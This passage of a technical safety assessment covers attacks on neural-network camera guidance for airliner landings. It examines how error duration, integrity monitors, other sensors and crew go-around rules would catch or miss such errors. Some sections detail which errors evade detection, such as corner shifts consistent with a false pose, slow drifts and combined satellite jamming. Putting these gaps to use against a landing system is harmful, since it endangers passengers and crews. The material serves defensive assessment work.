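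The proof holds only while the estimates stay in range, and a 90% target allows one in ten to fall outside, whether scattered or consecutive. On the reference approach, the last 2,300 m takes 33 seconds, so 10% of the images could form a single 3-second run of errors not covered by the proof. The ranges also came from changes in lighting, and a deliberate attack could push the estimates further out.

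The study gives no single tolerance in metres that an assessor could apply to another aircraft, because the ranges vary along the approach and depend on the controller.

### From small aircraft to an airliner

How long an error lasts depends heavily on speed. The table compares the two simulated aircraft with the reference airliner, assuming 10 images a second.

| | Li and colleagues | Shoouri and colleagues | Reference approach |
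|---|---|---|---|
| Ground speed | 10 m/s | 50 m/s | 70 m/s |
| Distance flown between images | 1 m | 5 m | 7 m |
| Time to fly 200 m | 20 s | 4 s | 2.9 s |
| Sideways drift from a 1-degree heading error | 0.17 m/s | 0.87 m/s | 1.2 m/s |

Suppose an object near the runway causes a 5 m error over 200 m of the approach. With the filter and aircraft response used earlier, this error would move the reference aircraft about 1.5 m. An aircraft with the same response times flying at 10 m/s would move 4.8 m, because it would spend seven times as long in the affected stretch. A slow simulation can therefore exaggerate the effect of an attack that works only over a fixed distance. But it also gives the aircraft far more time to recover before touchdown than an airliner would have.

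Other differences are harder to correct for. An airliner takes longer to roll and has wheels further from its centre. Neither study included wind, which leaves the controller less authority to correct errors. *FalconWing* (2025) tested an even smaller, ultra-light indoor aircraft. In simulation, its average sideways error at touchdown was 0.15 m when the controller used true positions and 0.37 m when it used the camera. Camera guidance made these landings less accurate, but the results don't show how much it would affect an airliner.

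In *GUARDIAN* (2026), a closed-loop attack on the camera images of a simulated taxiing aircraft could move it more than 10 m from the centre line, past the assumed runway edge. This shows that repeated small changes to the images can build up into a large movement, but a taxiing aircraft, unlike one on approach, steers with its wheels and can stop.

The methods and types of failure in these studies apply to an airliner better than the distances do. A developer should repeat the tests with the airliner's own flight model, autopilot and filter, at approach speed and in wind.

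### What a paper must report about duration

Suppose three papers each report that an attack caused a 10 m sideways error in 30% of images between a height of 60 m and the threshold. At 10 images a second, that is 37 of 123 images. The effect on the model aircraft depends on how those errors are arranged in time.

| Arrangement of the 37 errors | Movement of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Scattered, with random direction | Typically about 0.5 m |
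| Scattered evenly, all on one side | 2.6 m at the threshold |
| Consecutive, all on one side | Up to 3.8 m |

A paper therefore has to give the share of images affected, the direction of each error, and the length of the longest unbroken run of affected images. It also has to give the frame rate, because 37 consecutive images last 3.7 seconds at 10 images a second but only 1.2 seconds at 30.

Driving research already reports some data on how attack timing affects a vehicle's position. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on self-driving software, varied the interval between attacks and recorded the car's distance from the lane centre, in metres, at every step of a simulator running at 20 steps a second.

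The range of distances matters too, because the same pixel error corresponds to fewer metres as the aircraft gets closer. A paper should also show whether the error kept the same sign from one part of the approach to the next.

Researchers cannot use most public runway datasets to measure how long an error lasts or how much of it passes through a filter. *PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that LARD, LARD 2.0 and the similar BARS consist mainly of individual images, without the continuous sequences and inertial data that navigation software needs. The paper's simulator generates both, along with the aircraft's true position relative to the runway, so researchers could use it to make these measurements. But the simulated aircraft follows a prescribed path, so measuring how far an attack would move it requires a further test in which the camera's output steers the aircraft.

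## What automatic monitoring would detect

If an error lasts long enough to move the aircraft off course, the aircraft's software also has time to detect it. Integrity monitoring continuously checks whether a position estimate is safe to use. The true position isn't available for comparison, so the monitor checks for contradictions among the measurements in one image or between the camera and other sensors.

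### Contradictions within one image

Satellite receivers already check themselves in this way, usually with receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (2019), a paper on drones, describes RAIM's two functions: detecting a faulty satellite and calculating the protection levels, which are the largest position errors that the test is not expected to detect.

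RAIM needs more measurements than unknowns. The four runway corners give eight pixel coordinates, which leaves two spare measurements when the solver estimates both position and attitude, and five when other instruments supply the attitude.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, by Valentin, Katz and colleagues, adapted the detection half of RAIM to runway images:

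1. The network predicts the position of each corner and the standard deviation of its error.
2. The solver finds the pose that fits the predictions best.
3. The software calculates where the corners would appear from that pose. The gaps between these points and the predictions are the residuals.
4. It divides each residual by the predicted standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up.
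5. If the total exceeds a threshold, it rejects the whole set of corners.

If the errors are normally distributed and have the predicted sizes, the total follows a chi-squared distribution, so the developer can choose a threshold for any false-alarm rate. For one false alarm in 100,000 images, the threshold is about 23 with two spare measurements and 31 with five. The paper's text describes the last step correctly, but the printed algorithm reverses the comparison and would reject good fits.

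At 10 images a second, the reference aircraft takes 780 images between a height of 300 m and the runway threshold. With one false alarm per 100,000 images, about one approach in 130 would have a false alarm if the errors were independent from image to image.

Valentin and colleagues tested the check on 1,261 validation images. They simulated a mistake they had seen the network make, placing the far end of the runway 184 m too close. The totals for these cases were clearly separate from those for normal cases.

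The same mistake can be much harder to detect from other positions. On the reference approach at 860 m, it moves the far corners down by 5.7 pixels on the narrow camera and 0.7 on the wide one. With one-pixel noise and the thresholds above, the narrow camera's monitor would detect it in over 99% of images if attitude were supplied, but in only about 5% if attitude were estimated from the image. In the second case, the solver fits most of the discrepancy with a small change in pitch and height. This causes a height error of only about 0.9 m, so missing the mistake would do little harm.

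The test also depends on the network's uncertainty estimates. The monitor raises false alarms if they are too small and misses faults if they are too large. Valentin and colleagues found that their network's estimates were slightly too small and suggested increasing the standard deviations by about 20%, which would reduce every total by about 31%.

### From a passed test to a protection level

A fault can pass the test, so the monitor also needs a limit on how much harm an undetected fault could do. Bruvik and colleagues, from Stanford and Airbus, supplied this second half of RAIM in 2026. Their formula for each direction is

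protection level = worst slope × largest fault residual likely to be missed + noise multiplier × standard deviation of the estimate.

The slope is the position error a fault causes, divided by the residual it leaves. A steep slope means a fault moves the estimate a long way while leaving only a small residual. The software calculates the steepest slope for each corner and uses the largest of these.

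The other terms come from risk budgets. Bruvik and colleagues allowed a false-alarm probability of 10⁻⁵ and an integrity risk of 10⁻⁵, and assumed that each corner has a 10⁻⁴ chance of being faulty. They gave half the integrity risk to ordinary noise and half to undetected faults. With four corners, a fault occurs in about 4 images in 10,000, so the test may miss at most one fault in 80. At that miss rate, the largest fault residual that could go undetected is about 7 standard deviations when attitude comes from the image. The noise multiplier is about 4.6.

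The simulation used a runway 50 m wide and 3 km long, seen by the narrow camera with one-pixel noise. On a 3-degree path at 2 km, with attitude estimated from the image, the along-track protection level exceeded 700 m. The paper gives the sideways and vertical levels as 24 to 52 m without repeating the distance. With the same settings, the formula gives about 23 m sideways and 54 m vertically at 2 km, so the two ends of the range appear to be the sideways and vertical levels at that distance. Of the 23 m, about 19 m allows for an undetected fault and 4 m for ordinary noise.

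Supplying the attitude reduced the levels to under 140 m along the track, about 2.5 m sideways and about 6 m vertically. The table also gives values for the reference runway at 860 m, calculated with the same formula and budgets.

| Distance and camera | Attitude | Sideways | Height | Along-track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km, narrow (published) | From image | 24 m | 52 m | Over 700 m |
| 2 km, narrow (published) | Supplied | About 2.5 m | About 6 m | Under 140 m |
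| 860 m, narrow | From image | 18 m | 39 m | 460 m |
| 860 m, narrow | Supplied | 1.7 m | 3.8 m | 56 m |
| 860 m, wide | Supplied | 14 m | 32 m | 470 m |

The method assumes that small pixel changes have proportional effects on position, so the largest figures are rough.

### Comparison with the alert limits

If a protection level is above the alert limit, the monitor declares the camera unavailable, even if the estimate is accurate. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), a paper on locating vehicles in road tunnels, sets out a fuller rule with three states. The system is "nominal" if the protection level is within the alert limit and all checks pass, "degraded" if the protection level is too high or the sensors detect too little, and "fallback" if the protection level itself, the timing or the object's identity is in doubt. For a landing camera, "fallback" would include doubt about which runway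 it has detected.

The Category I alert limits are 40 m horizontally and 10 to 35 m vertically. When attitude is taken from the image, the vertical protection level is too high at both distances. When attitude is supplied, the narrow camera meets even the 10 m vertical limit, but the wide camera at 860 m meets only the 35 m limit.

The horizontal limit is harder to meet because it covers errors along the track as well as sideways. Strictly, no row in the table meets it. A developer could argue that a straight approach needs less accuracy along the track, since a 56 m error in that direction changes the height of the path by only 2.9 m. But a regulator would have to accept this as a new requirement.

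The integrity budget also differs. Category I allows a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁷ for a whole approach, one fiftieth of what Bruvik and colleagues used for a single estimate. Tightening their budget to 2 × 10⁻⁷ would raise the levels by only about a fifth. However, the four-corner monitor with image-derived attitude cannot cover faults in two or more corners of the same image, and the chance of such faults would take up 30% of that budget.

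This makes the assumed fault rate critical. If each corner were faulty in 1.3 images per thousand instead of 0.1, the chance of two or more faulty corners would use up even the original 10⁻⁵ budget, and the method could not give a finite protection level. Satellite operators can estimate fault rates from years of records, but no such records exist for neural networks that locate runway corners. Bruvik and colleagues say the real rate must be bounded before anyone relies on these protection levels in operation.

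The "supplied" rows also treat the attitude as exact. At 2 km, a heading error of 0.1 degrees would shift every corner by about 13 pixels on the narrow camera and move the position estimate about 4 m sideways, more than the 2.5 m protection level. The residual test would almost always detect this error, because no change of position shifts near and far corners equally. To avoid constant alarms, the developer would have to include the attitude error in the calculation, which would raise the protection levels.

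### Errors that leave no residual

If the network places all four corners exactly where they would appear from a point 12 m to the side of the aircraft, the solver finds that point with zero residual. With the narrow camera at 860 m and attitude supplied, the monitor would report a sideways protection level of 1.7 m, while the real error would be seven times as large.

The protection level's guarantee holds only if ordinary errors are normally distributed with the predicted sizes, faults affect corners independently and at the assumed rate, and no more than one corner is faulty. Bruvik and colleagues state that the protection level would be infinite without some restriction on the possible faults, because a fault that matches another pose can shift the estimate by any amount without leaving a residual. Valentin and colleagues warn that their test weakens as the corner errors become more closely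 related, and that in the extreme case it cannot detect the fault at all.

Monitoring is restricted to one faulty corner because the remaining good corners must be able to determine the pose by themselves to expose a fault. Three corners give six coordinates, exactly enough for position and attitude, so a four-corner system can monitor one faulty corner. If attitude is supplied, two corners are enough to determine position, so the system could in principle monitor two faulty corners.

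Supplying the attitude also makes more errors detectable. The eight coordinates can change in eight independent ways. A solver that estimates the full pose can absorb six of these changes, while one that estimates only position can absorb three. But those three produce false movements sideways, vertically and along the track, which are the errors that matter for landing.

Independence is a reasonable starting point for random faults. Under the paper's assumptions, all four corners would be faulty in about one image in 10¹⁶. That probability doesn't apply to an attack, which can affect every corner at once, or to some ordinary failures. If the runway database placed the whole runway 3 m to the left, the corners would still fit. A parallel runway of the same size would fit too, although one of a different length or width might leave a residual.

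An attack that moves the corners without regard to the runway's shape may well leave a large residual and so be detected. Neither paper tested its monitor against a deliberate attack, so the proportion that would be caught is unknown. An assessor should ask for both the residual total and the position error for every attacked image, including those with the largest errors.

#### Adding more features

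Using more runway features gives the monitor more spare measurements. In Bruvik and colleagues' simulation at 1 km, with attitude estimated from the image, going from four keypoints to 30 cut the along-track protection level from over 400 m to under 26 m. With five or more keypoints, the monitor can also allow for two faulty ones.

Fritsch and colleagues' runway lines could serve the same purpose. The researchers count an image as usable if the detector finds at least three accurate features, but a monitor needs more because it relies on the extra features. In one of their designs, the same network layers detect both the lines and the corners. The same problem could cause errors in both, so a developer can't assume that the errors are independent.

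Close to the runway, the near corners leave the picture, and the monitor has only the four coordinates of the two far corners. That is too few to determine the full pose, and only one more than the position needs. If either far corner is faulty, the other cannot determine the position alone, so a monitor that uses only corners can no longer protect against a single faulty corner.

### Comparing the camera with other sensors

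A sensor that doesn't use the image can reveal an error even when the error is perfectly consistent with the runway's geometry. Klushyn and colleagues call for such navigation-level checks, among other safeguards, because their network's predicted uncertainty did not reliably rise when the camera failed in fog.

A monitor should compare the camera's position estimate with one calculated without the camera, before the software blends the camera with the other sensors. If a camera with a weight of 0.3 is 10 m out, it pulls the combined position 3 m towards its own estimate, so the two differ by only 7 m. The gap may shrink further if the software uses the combined position to correct its other sensors.

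Automatic monitoring also has to tolerate the other sensor's errors. The table shows how much error each source can have at a height of 60 m and still meet its own standard. The satellite figures are 95% values, and those in the "sideways" column cover error in any horizontal direction.

| Source | Sideways | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Basic GPS | 15 m | 33 m |
| Satellite guidance for Category I | 16 m | 4 to 6 m |
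| ILS, Category I | 13.2 m | 4.5 m |
| ILS, Category III | 3.8 m | 2.4 m |

With limits tighter than these, the monitor would sometimes flag the camera when the error was in the other source. It could therefore miss a 12 m sideways bias when comparing the camera with any source except the Category III localizer. Most equipment performs better than its standard requires, so a developer who has measured the actual errors can justify tighter limits.

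Ordinary camera errors widen the limits further, especially for distance. With no rotation or contrast change, Theau and Ducoffe's pipeline had a median position error of about 201 m. Even with the true corner positions, the median error was about 70 m. A comparison of total distance would have to allow for errors of that size, so the monitor should compare each direction separately.

#### Satellite position and ILS

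Satellite position can reveal an error in any direction, including the choice of a wrong runway. ILS can reveal sideways and height errors, but its two beams don't show the distance to the runway directly.

The software can make these comparisons for every image, but it would normally smooth the difference to avoid false alarms. With a time constant of 2 seconds, the smoothed difference would cross a 15 m limit 2.8 seconds after a sudden 20 m error, and the reference aircraft would fly 194 m in that time. This delay is within the 6 seconds allowed for a satellite warning on a Category I approach, but longer than the 2 seconds allowed for a Category III localizer. A 12 m error would never cross the limit, so this check would not detect it.

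If the monitor has only two sources and they disagree, it can warn the crew but cannot safely choose between them, because either could be wrong. Klushyn and colleagues point out that aircraft and vehicles on the ground can disturb the ILS signal, and that satellite landing systems are vulnerable to jamming and to spoofing, the broadcast of false signals. With a third independent source, the software can look for the one that disagrees with the other two.

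Research that combines cameras with satellite navigation has often looked for faults in the satellites. *IM-GIV* (2024), which combines satellite, inertial and camera data, detects satellite faults and notes that few studies have covered the integrity of this combination. *A Particle Filtering Framework for Integrity Risk of GNSS-Camera Sensor Fusion* (2021) added errors of 100 m and 200 m to satellite measurements and calculated a much smaller integrity risk with a 16 m alert limit than with an 8 m one. These results don't show whether satellite measurements would reveal a 10 m camera error.

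#### Radar altimeter

The radar altimeter can reveal a height error almost at once, but it cannot detect a sideways one. Over uneven ground, its reading can also differ from a correct camera estimate, by 6 m in the regulators' sea wall case. To avoid false alarms, the monitor would need either a stored profile of the ground or a limit above 6 m. Such a limit would be far looser than the 2 m low bias that a system only just meeting the touchdown limits can tolerate.

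The comparison is much more direct over the runway, but by then the aircraft is only about 6 seconds from touchdown and the camera may already have guided it to the wrong height.

#### Inertial sensors

Inertial sensors provide the fastest check for a jump in the camera's estimate, and they can also check attitude. When Bruvik and colleagues' solver estimated roll and heading from the image at 2 km, the protection levels for both were above 4 degrees. An airliner's inertial system would therefore reveal much smaller errors than the image could rule out.

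A slowly growing error is harder to detect. If the inertial velocity may be wrong by 0.5 m/s, the monitor cannot distinguish a camera error growing at that rate from inertial drift. Such an error would reach 10 m in 20 seconds. More accurate inertial sensors or recent satellite corrections would reduce the error that could go undetected.

### When the camera replaces the other sources

When an aircraft uses the camera because satellite signals or the ILS are unavailable, it also loses its best cross-checks. If jamming blocks the satellite signals at an airport with a working ILS, the aircraft can still check the camera against the localizer and glide path. If the airport also has no ILS, only the inertial sensors and altimeters remain, and nothing independent of the camera measures the aircraft's sideways position relative to the runway.

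If satellite signals fail, the inertial system can keep updating the last good position for a while. With a velocity error of 0.5 m/s, that position would drift by 39 m in the 78 seconds it takes to descend from a height of 300 m to the threshold. If the signals had failed ten minutes earlier, it would have drifted by 300 m. A 39 m error might be small enough to rule out a distant parallel runway, but with either error the system could not confirm that the aircraft was within a few metres of the centre line.

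The same attacker could block satellite signals and attack the camera, so an assessor should not multiply the probabilities of the two events as if they were independent. For a camera meant to work without satellites or ILS, the assessor should assume that no other sensor will detect a steady sideways error of a few metres, unless the developer can name one that stays available and show how small an error it can detect.

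## Decision height, go-around rules and what a crew would notice

If no other sensor can reveal a camera error, the crew have to notice it themselves. They follow firm rules on when to abandon an approach, but most of those rules depend on cockpit displays. If those displays use the camera's position estimate, a steady error in that estimate won't appear on them, and the crew can obey every rule while flying off the correct path.

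### The rules that end an approach

ICAO bars crews from continuing an instrument approach lower than 300 m (1,000 ft) above the airport, or into the final approach segment, unless the reported visibility or runway visual range meets the airport's landing minimum.

The crew must also settle the aircraft on its path in good time. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Stabilized Approach*, a briefing note for airline crews, recommends that they do so by 1,000 ft above the airport in cloud and by 500 ft in visual conditions. On the reference approach, those heights come about 79 and 37 seconds before the threshold. An approach counts as stabilised if:

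- the aircraft is on the correct path and needs only small changes in heading and pitch;
- its speed is no lower than the reference landing speed and no more than 20 knots above it;
- it has its landing gear and flaps set for landing, with suitable power, and the crew have finished their checklists;
- it descends at no more than 1,000 ft per minute (5.1 m/s);
- on an ILS approach, it is within one dot of the localizer and glide path, the dots being the marks on the deviation display. Categories II and III use a narrower localizer band.

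If any value goes outside its limit, the pilot who is not flying should call out the deviation. If the approach is not stable at the required height, or becomes unstable below it, the crew should go around immediately.

*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report to the Foundation, proposed a more lenient scheme for airlines to try. The crew would set the gear and flaps by 1,000 ft and stabilise the approach by 500 ft, but would not have to go around from an unstable approach until 300 ft, about 21 seconds before the threshold. The proposal lets an unstable approach in cloud continue for up to 58 seconds longer, so an assessor should ask which scheme an airline uses.

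At decision height, the crew must judge the approach by eye. For Category II, EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATII.101 Applicability* (2022) requires a go-around unless they find both the aircraft's position and its approach path satisfactory. This judgement does not depend on the camera if the pilot looks at the real scene rather than a display drawn by the camera's software.

Category II aircraft also need automatic excess-deviation alerts. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATII.113 Flight path and speed control* (2022) requires the alert to operate once the aircraft is too far off the path for a pilot to land safely from there, using the available visual references, without exceptional skill. EASA accepts settings of up to 25 microamps for the localizer and 75 for the glide path. The alert must come within one second and work from a height of at least 90 m down to decision height, although the glide path alert should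 switch off below 30 m.

EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) also covers these alerts on Category III aircraft. EASA's *CS AWO.B.SACATI.113 Flight path and speed control* applies the same recovery principle to Category I approaches with specially approved lower limits.

### What a dot is worth in metres

A localizer receiver measures the difference in strength between two tones in the beam. Under ICAO's standard sensitivity, this difference changes by 0.00145 for each metre the aircraft moves sideways at the threshold. On a display with two dots on each side, one dot corresponds to a difference of 0.0775, or 0.0775 ÷ 0.00145 = 53 m at the threshold. The threshold is 3,300 m from the antenna. At a height of 60 m on the reference approach, the aircraft is 4,160 m from the antenna, so one dot corresponds to 53 × 4,160 ÷ 3,300 = 67 m.

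On the glide path, one dot normally corresponds to 12% of the path angle, which is very nearly 12% of the aircraft's height.

| Height | One dot, localizer | Category II alert, localizer (25 microamps) | One dot, glide path (also the Category II alert, 75 microamps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 142 m | Not required | 36 m |
| 150 m | 95 m | Not required | 18 m |
| 90 m | 77 m | 26 m | 10.8 m |
| 60 m | 67 m | 22 m | 7.2 m |
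| 30 m | 58 m | 19 m | 3.6 m |

These sensitivities come from a version of Annex 10 from around 2000, so an assessor should confirm them in the current text and for the runway in question. ICAO also lets the localizer sensitivity of a Category I or II installation differ from the nominal value by up to 17%, so one dot at a height of 60 m could represent 58 to 81 m. A Category I glide path may have a nominal dot of 7 to 14% of the path angle, or 4.2 to 8.4 m at that height.

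The one-dot rule is therefore almost useless for judging sideways landing accuracy. At a height of 60 m, an aircraft could be 67 m from the centre line, three times as far out as the runway edge, and still be within one dot. The rule is much stricter vertically, where one dot is close to the errors that matter.

A camera system has no beam, so its developer must choose how many metres each dot represents. If the developer copies the ILS scale to make the display look familiar, it will also be as insensitive to sideways errors as an ILS display.

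### Why the needles stay centred

Deviation displays show distance from the commanded path, so a steady 12 m camera bias leaves the needles centred. The speed, heading and rate of descent are normal, so the approach meets the stabilised criteria and the monitoring pilot has nothing to call out. An excess-deviation alert that uses the camera's output does not trigger either. A spoofed ILS signal would mislead the crew in the same way.

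An error that grows slowly can also stay within the descent-rate limit. The reference aircraft descends at 3.7 m/s and the limit is 5.1 m/s, so a height error could put it 14 m lower than intended after ten seconds without exceeding the limit.

If a working ILS drove a separate display, the crew could see the error but might not recognise it as a problem, because a 12 m sideways error at a height of 60 m moves the ILS needle by less than a fifth of a dot. This is about 13 microamps, roughly half the Category II alert setting. The alert would not operate until the aircraft was 22 m off the centre line at that height, or 19 m off at a height of 30 m. An alert based on a perfect ILS would therefore not operate for any of the largest sideways biases found earlier to meet the touchdown requirement, which ranged from 2.2 m to 10.6 m depending on how accurately the aircraft normally lands.

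Height errors are easier to notice. If the aircraft flies 5 m low, the glide path needle reaches one dot at a height of about 42 m, which triggers the alert. If it flies 2 m low, the needle reaches only just over half a dot by 30 m, where the alert switches off. A 2 m bias uses up the whole touchdown margin of an aircraft that only just meets the requirement.

Category III aircraft need two receivers. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.113 Installed equipment* (2022) requires each pilot's station to show deviation from a source independent of the other pilot's display. A developer might try to meet this requirement with two cameras, but if both use the same network and capture the same altered scene, both displays could show the same wrong position. An assessor should ask for a second source that does not use runway images.

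The flight tests that support approval can have the same weakness. For Category II, EASA accepts 46 approaches without a failure as evidence, with 90% confidence, that no more than 5% of approaches would be unsatisfactory. If the testers judged tracking by a biased camera's own deviation signal, the system could pass all 46 while flying beside the centre line. EASA's simulation method avoids this by comparing the aircraft's position with the intended path. A developer who flight-tests a camera should measure deviation using an independent position reference.

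### What a pilot can see at decision height

When an aircraft is on the centre line with its wings level, the pilot sees the runway's centre line run straight up the windscreen. If the aircraft is off to one side, the line appears to lean, and the tangent of the lean angle is the sideways error divided by the height of the pilot's eyes above the runway.

| Sideways error | Lean at 60 m | Lean at 30 m | Lean at 15 m |
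|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2° | 4° | 8° |
| 5 m | 5° | 9° | 18° |
| 12 m | 11° | 22° | 39° |

The cue becomes stronger as the aircraft descends, but the crew has less time to act on it. A small lean in the centre line is also easy to mistake for bank. At 60 m, a 2 m error makes the line lean about as much as 2 degrees of bank would, and in fog the crew has no visible horizon to tell them apart. These angles don't show how reliably pilots notice the lean, so a developer who relies on the crew to catch a bias should test that in a simulator with pilots who don't expect one.

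Height is harder to judge in poor visibility. When the visual range is 550 m, a pilot at a height of 60 m can detect a sideways error from the approach lights, because they mark the extended centre line, but the lights give little indication of height. The threshold comes into view at about 44 m. The point where the straight path meets the runway appears at about 29 m, less than four seconds before the aircraft crosses the threshold.

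In clear weather, lights beside many runways show whether the aircraft is on the correct slope. Under Blajev and Curtis's proposal, a visual approach is stable if these lights show it between 2.75 and 3.25 degrees. At a height of 60 m, the reference aircraft could be up to about 5.5 m low or 4.6 m high and still be within that range. A pilot could therefore see the whole runway, apply the criterion correctly and accept a height bias that uses up the touchdown margin.

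### How far a pilot can correct

A pilot who notices a sideways error has to make an S-turn, banking towards the centre line and then the other way to straighten up. If the aircraft could change bank instantly, it would move sideways by

g × tan(bank angle) × (duration ÷ 2)²,

where g is 9.81 m/s². With 5 degrees of bank, a 10-second S-turn moves it 21 m. If each 5-degree change of bank takes a second, the distance falls to about 17 m, so 20 m is a reasonable round figure. Halfway through the turn, the aircraft is moving sideways at about 4 m/s and heading 3 to 4 degrees away from the runway direction.

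The distances in the table assume the pilot takes two seconds to recognise the error and take over. They don't include the time needed to change bank, so they are slightly optimistic.

| Height at which the pilot sees the error | Correction with wings level by the threshold | Correction with wings level 2 s before touchdown |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 23 m | 45 m |
| 45 m | 8 m | 23 m |
| 30 m | 1 m | 9 m |
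| 15 m | None | 1 m |

A pilot who sees a 12 m error at the usual Category I decision height can correct it before the threshold. At the lowest Category II decision height, 30 m, there is too little time to remove the whole error and be flying straight two seconds before touchdown. A partial correction could still make the landing acceptable, because the aircraft need not return exactly to the centre line. But a large turn at that height risks touching down while the aircraft is still drifting, so going around may be safer.

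At a height of 30 m, the localizer alert triggers at a 19 m offset, which is close to this limit. The reference aircraft then has about 10 seconds before touchdown, and a 20 m S-turn fits in that time only if the pilot starts at once and straightens up just as the wheels touch. An assessor should therefore not take the 25-microamp setting, the loosest EASA accepts, as proof that every pilot can land from that offset.

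The pilot also has to disconnect the autopilot. While it is still following the camera, it will steer back towards the false path.

### Category III, where there may be nothing to see

EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.101 Applicability* (2022) divides these approaches by how much the pilot can still contribute.

| Decision height | What the pilot does visually |
|---|---|
| Below 30 m, down to 15 m | Decides whether to land, and can land manually if the guidance fails below decision height |
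| Below 15 m | Checks that visibility is good enough to take over, mainly for the landing roll |
| None | Makes no visual decision before landing |

Even in the first row, a manual landing protects the aircraft only if someone knows that the guidance has failed. At a height of 15 m, a 12 m error would make the centre line appear to lean by 39 degrees, and a pilot who could see enough of the line would probably notice. The pilot could correct only about 1 m of the error before touchdown, so would have to land off the centre line or go around. With no decision height, a biased camera could guide the aircraft to the ground without anyone being required to look for the runway.

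Category III rules also change how the crew respond to a warning. For the lowest Category III approaches, EASA requires a fail-operational system, which can complete the landing after a failure. The manufacturer sets an alert height for the system, at least 30 m and normally no more than 90 m. If one of the duplicated systems fails above that height, the crew go around unless they can revert to a higher decision height. If it fails below that height, they continue, because the remaining equipment can land the aircraft. This makes sense if the systems fail independently. But if two cameras share a weakness and a monitor rejects only one of them, the crew would continue the landing relying on the other camera, which is also wrong.

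An aircraft certified for Category III must be able to go around safely at any point down to touchdown, and EASA expects some aircraft to touch the runway briefly during the go-around. The wheels must therefore be over the runway. If an aircraft's outer wheel is 4.3 m from its centre, that wheel would touch the ground beside the runway when the aircraft is more than about 18 m off the centre line.

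EASA cautions that its Category III material may not suit precision approach aids other than ILS, the microwave landing system and satellite landing systems. The developer of a camera-based landing system would have to agree with the regulator on how each of these protections applies to it.

### How often crews go around

Crews do not always go around when the rules require it. Blajev and Curtis, citing earlier industry studies, report that 3.5 to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews continue 95 to 97% of those to landing. *Development of Possible Go-Around Criteria for Transport Aircraft*, a NASA paper, repeats the estimate that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around, but does not measure it independently.

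To find out why, the Presage Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,340 pilots online for the project, recruiting them through airlines, pilot associations and social media. Each pilot described their most recent unstable approach or go-around. If a pilot had experienced both, the researchers chose one at random. In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the wind, runway condition and runway length in an imagined approach and asked how large a deviation would make the pilot go around.

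The surveyed pilots considered the existing criteria unrealistic and had little awareness of the risks. They chose to take part and answered from memory, so the survey is better evidence of their reasoning than of how often pilots break the rules.

The 3% figure can't be used as the probability that a crew would go around after noticing a camera bias, because most unstable approaches involve something the crew can see on their instruments, such as a high speed, and believe they can fix. A runway that appears in the wrong place might alarm them more. But crews so often continue despite a clear rule and a visible deviation that an assessor can't assume a prompt go-around.

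Passing the stability checks doesn't guarantee a good landing. In a Foundation study covering 16 years of runway excursions, just over half of the landing excursions followed a fully stable approach.

Recorded flight data give a better measure of how often crews go around for any reason. The project examined almost 500,000 flights and found more than 1,500 go-arounds, or one in 340 approaches. Crews began 40% of them below 500 ft, 15% below 200 ft and 7% below 50 ft. About one approach in 2,300 therefore ended in a go-around begun below 200 ft, the usual Category I decision height. A short-haul pilot flies only one or two go-arounds of any kind a year, and a long-haul pilot one every two or three years.

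### Needless go-arounds

An attack can do harm without causing a bad landing. If it hides the runway from the detector or sets off the monitor, the crew may abandon an approach that was on course.

For Categories II and III, EASA limits this harm by allowing no more than 5% of approaches to end in a go-around below 500 ft (about 150 m) because of the system's performance or reliability. At the false-alarm rate used earlier, one per 100,000 images, a camera monitor would cause a go-around below that height on about one approach in 270 if crews always responded. That would easily meet the 5% limit but more than double the current rate of go-arounds for all reasons combined.

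A go-around carries its own risks. Blajev and Curtis found that one in ten go-around reports recorded a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits or running low on fuel. Go-around accidents are less common than approach and landing accidents, but they kill more people per accident.

The project also reviewed 64 published accidents and incidents that involved a go-around between 2000 and 2012. The reviewers classed 18 of the go-arounds as high risk, 25 as moderate risk and 21 as no risk. They did not choose the events at random, so these proportions don't apply to ordinary go-arounds. High-risk go-arounds were more likely than moderate-risk ones to begin below decision height, to surprise the crew and to involve inexperienced pilots. The situation was already complex in 50% of the high-risk cases, compared with 8% of the moderate-risk ones.

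A late camera alarm would create several of these conditions at once. An alarm at 300 m gives the crew time to prepare, but one at 40 m surprises them close to the ground. An assessor who counts a triggered monitor as a successful defence should also record the height at which it triggered.

Tightening the monitor's limits therefore adds risk of its own. Blajev and Curtis argue that crews should go around only when continuing is riskier than the go-around itself. For an aircraft that only just meets the touchdown limits, a 2 m sideways bias raises the chance of landing too far to one side to about 8 in a million. A go-around in that case would replace this very small risk with a one-in-ten chance of a potentially hazardous outcome, if the reported rate holds. Many of those outcomes are much less serious than leaving the runway, so comparing the two figures isn't enough to decide when to go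 around. But the difference between them is a reason for a monitor not to order a go-around for every error it can detect.

Repeated go-arounds would affect the whole airport. Suppose a busy runway handles 30 approaches an hour. Normally, one aircraft would go around about every 11 hours. If an attack made 10% of approaches fail, three aircraft an hour would have to rejoin the queue, and landings would fall to 27 an hour. Each go-around burns extra fuel, delays the flight, and may end in a diversion.

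Controllers would also have to keep these aircraft clear of departures. In the project's review, five go-arounds became risky because controllers misjudged the conflict with an aircraft taking off. Four led to a significant loss of separation, and the fifth exposed an aircraft to another's wake.

Random false alarms would rarely affect the same aircraft twice, but an altered object near the runway would still be there on the next approach. The second attempt could fail for the same reason, with less fuel left. Controllers could switch arrivals to another runway or form of guidance. If aircraft were using cameras because satellite signals and the ILS were unavailable, and the weather ruled out a visual approach, the aircraft would have to divert.

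## Reported attacks measured against the requirements

To judge a published attack, an assessor needs to know the size of the error in metres, its direction, the height at which it occurs, how long it lasts, and whether a monitor or the crew would catch it. Few studies report all of these. The most complete results, which come from an attack on ILS rather than on a camera, are a useful standard for judging the camera studies.

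### False ILS signals in a simulated landing

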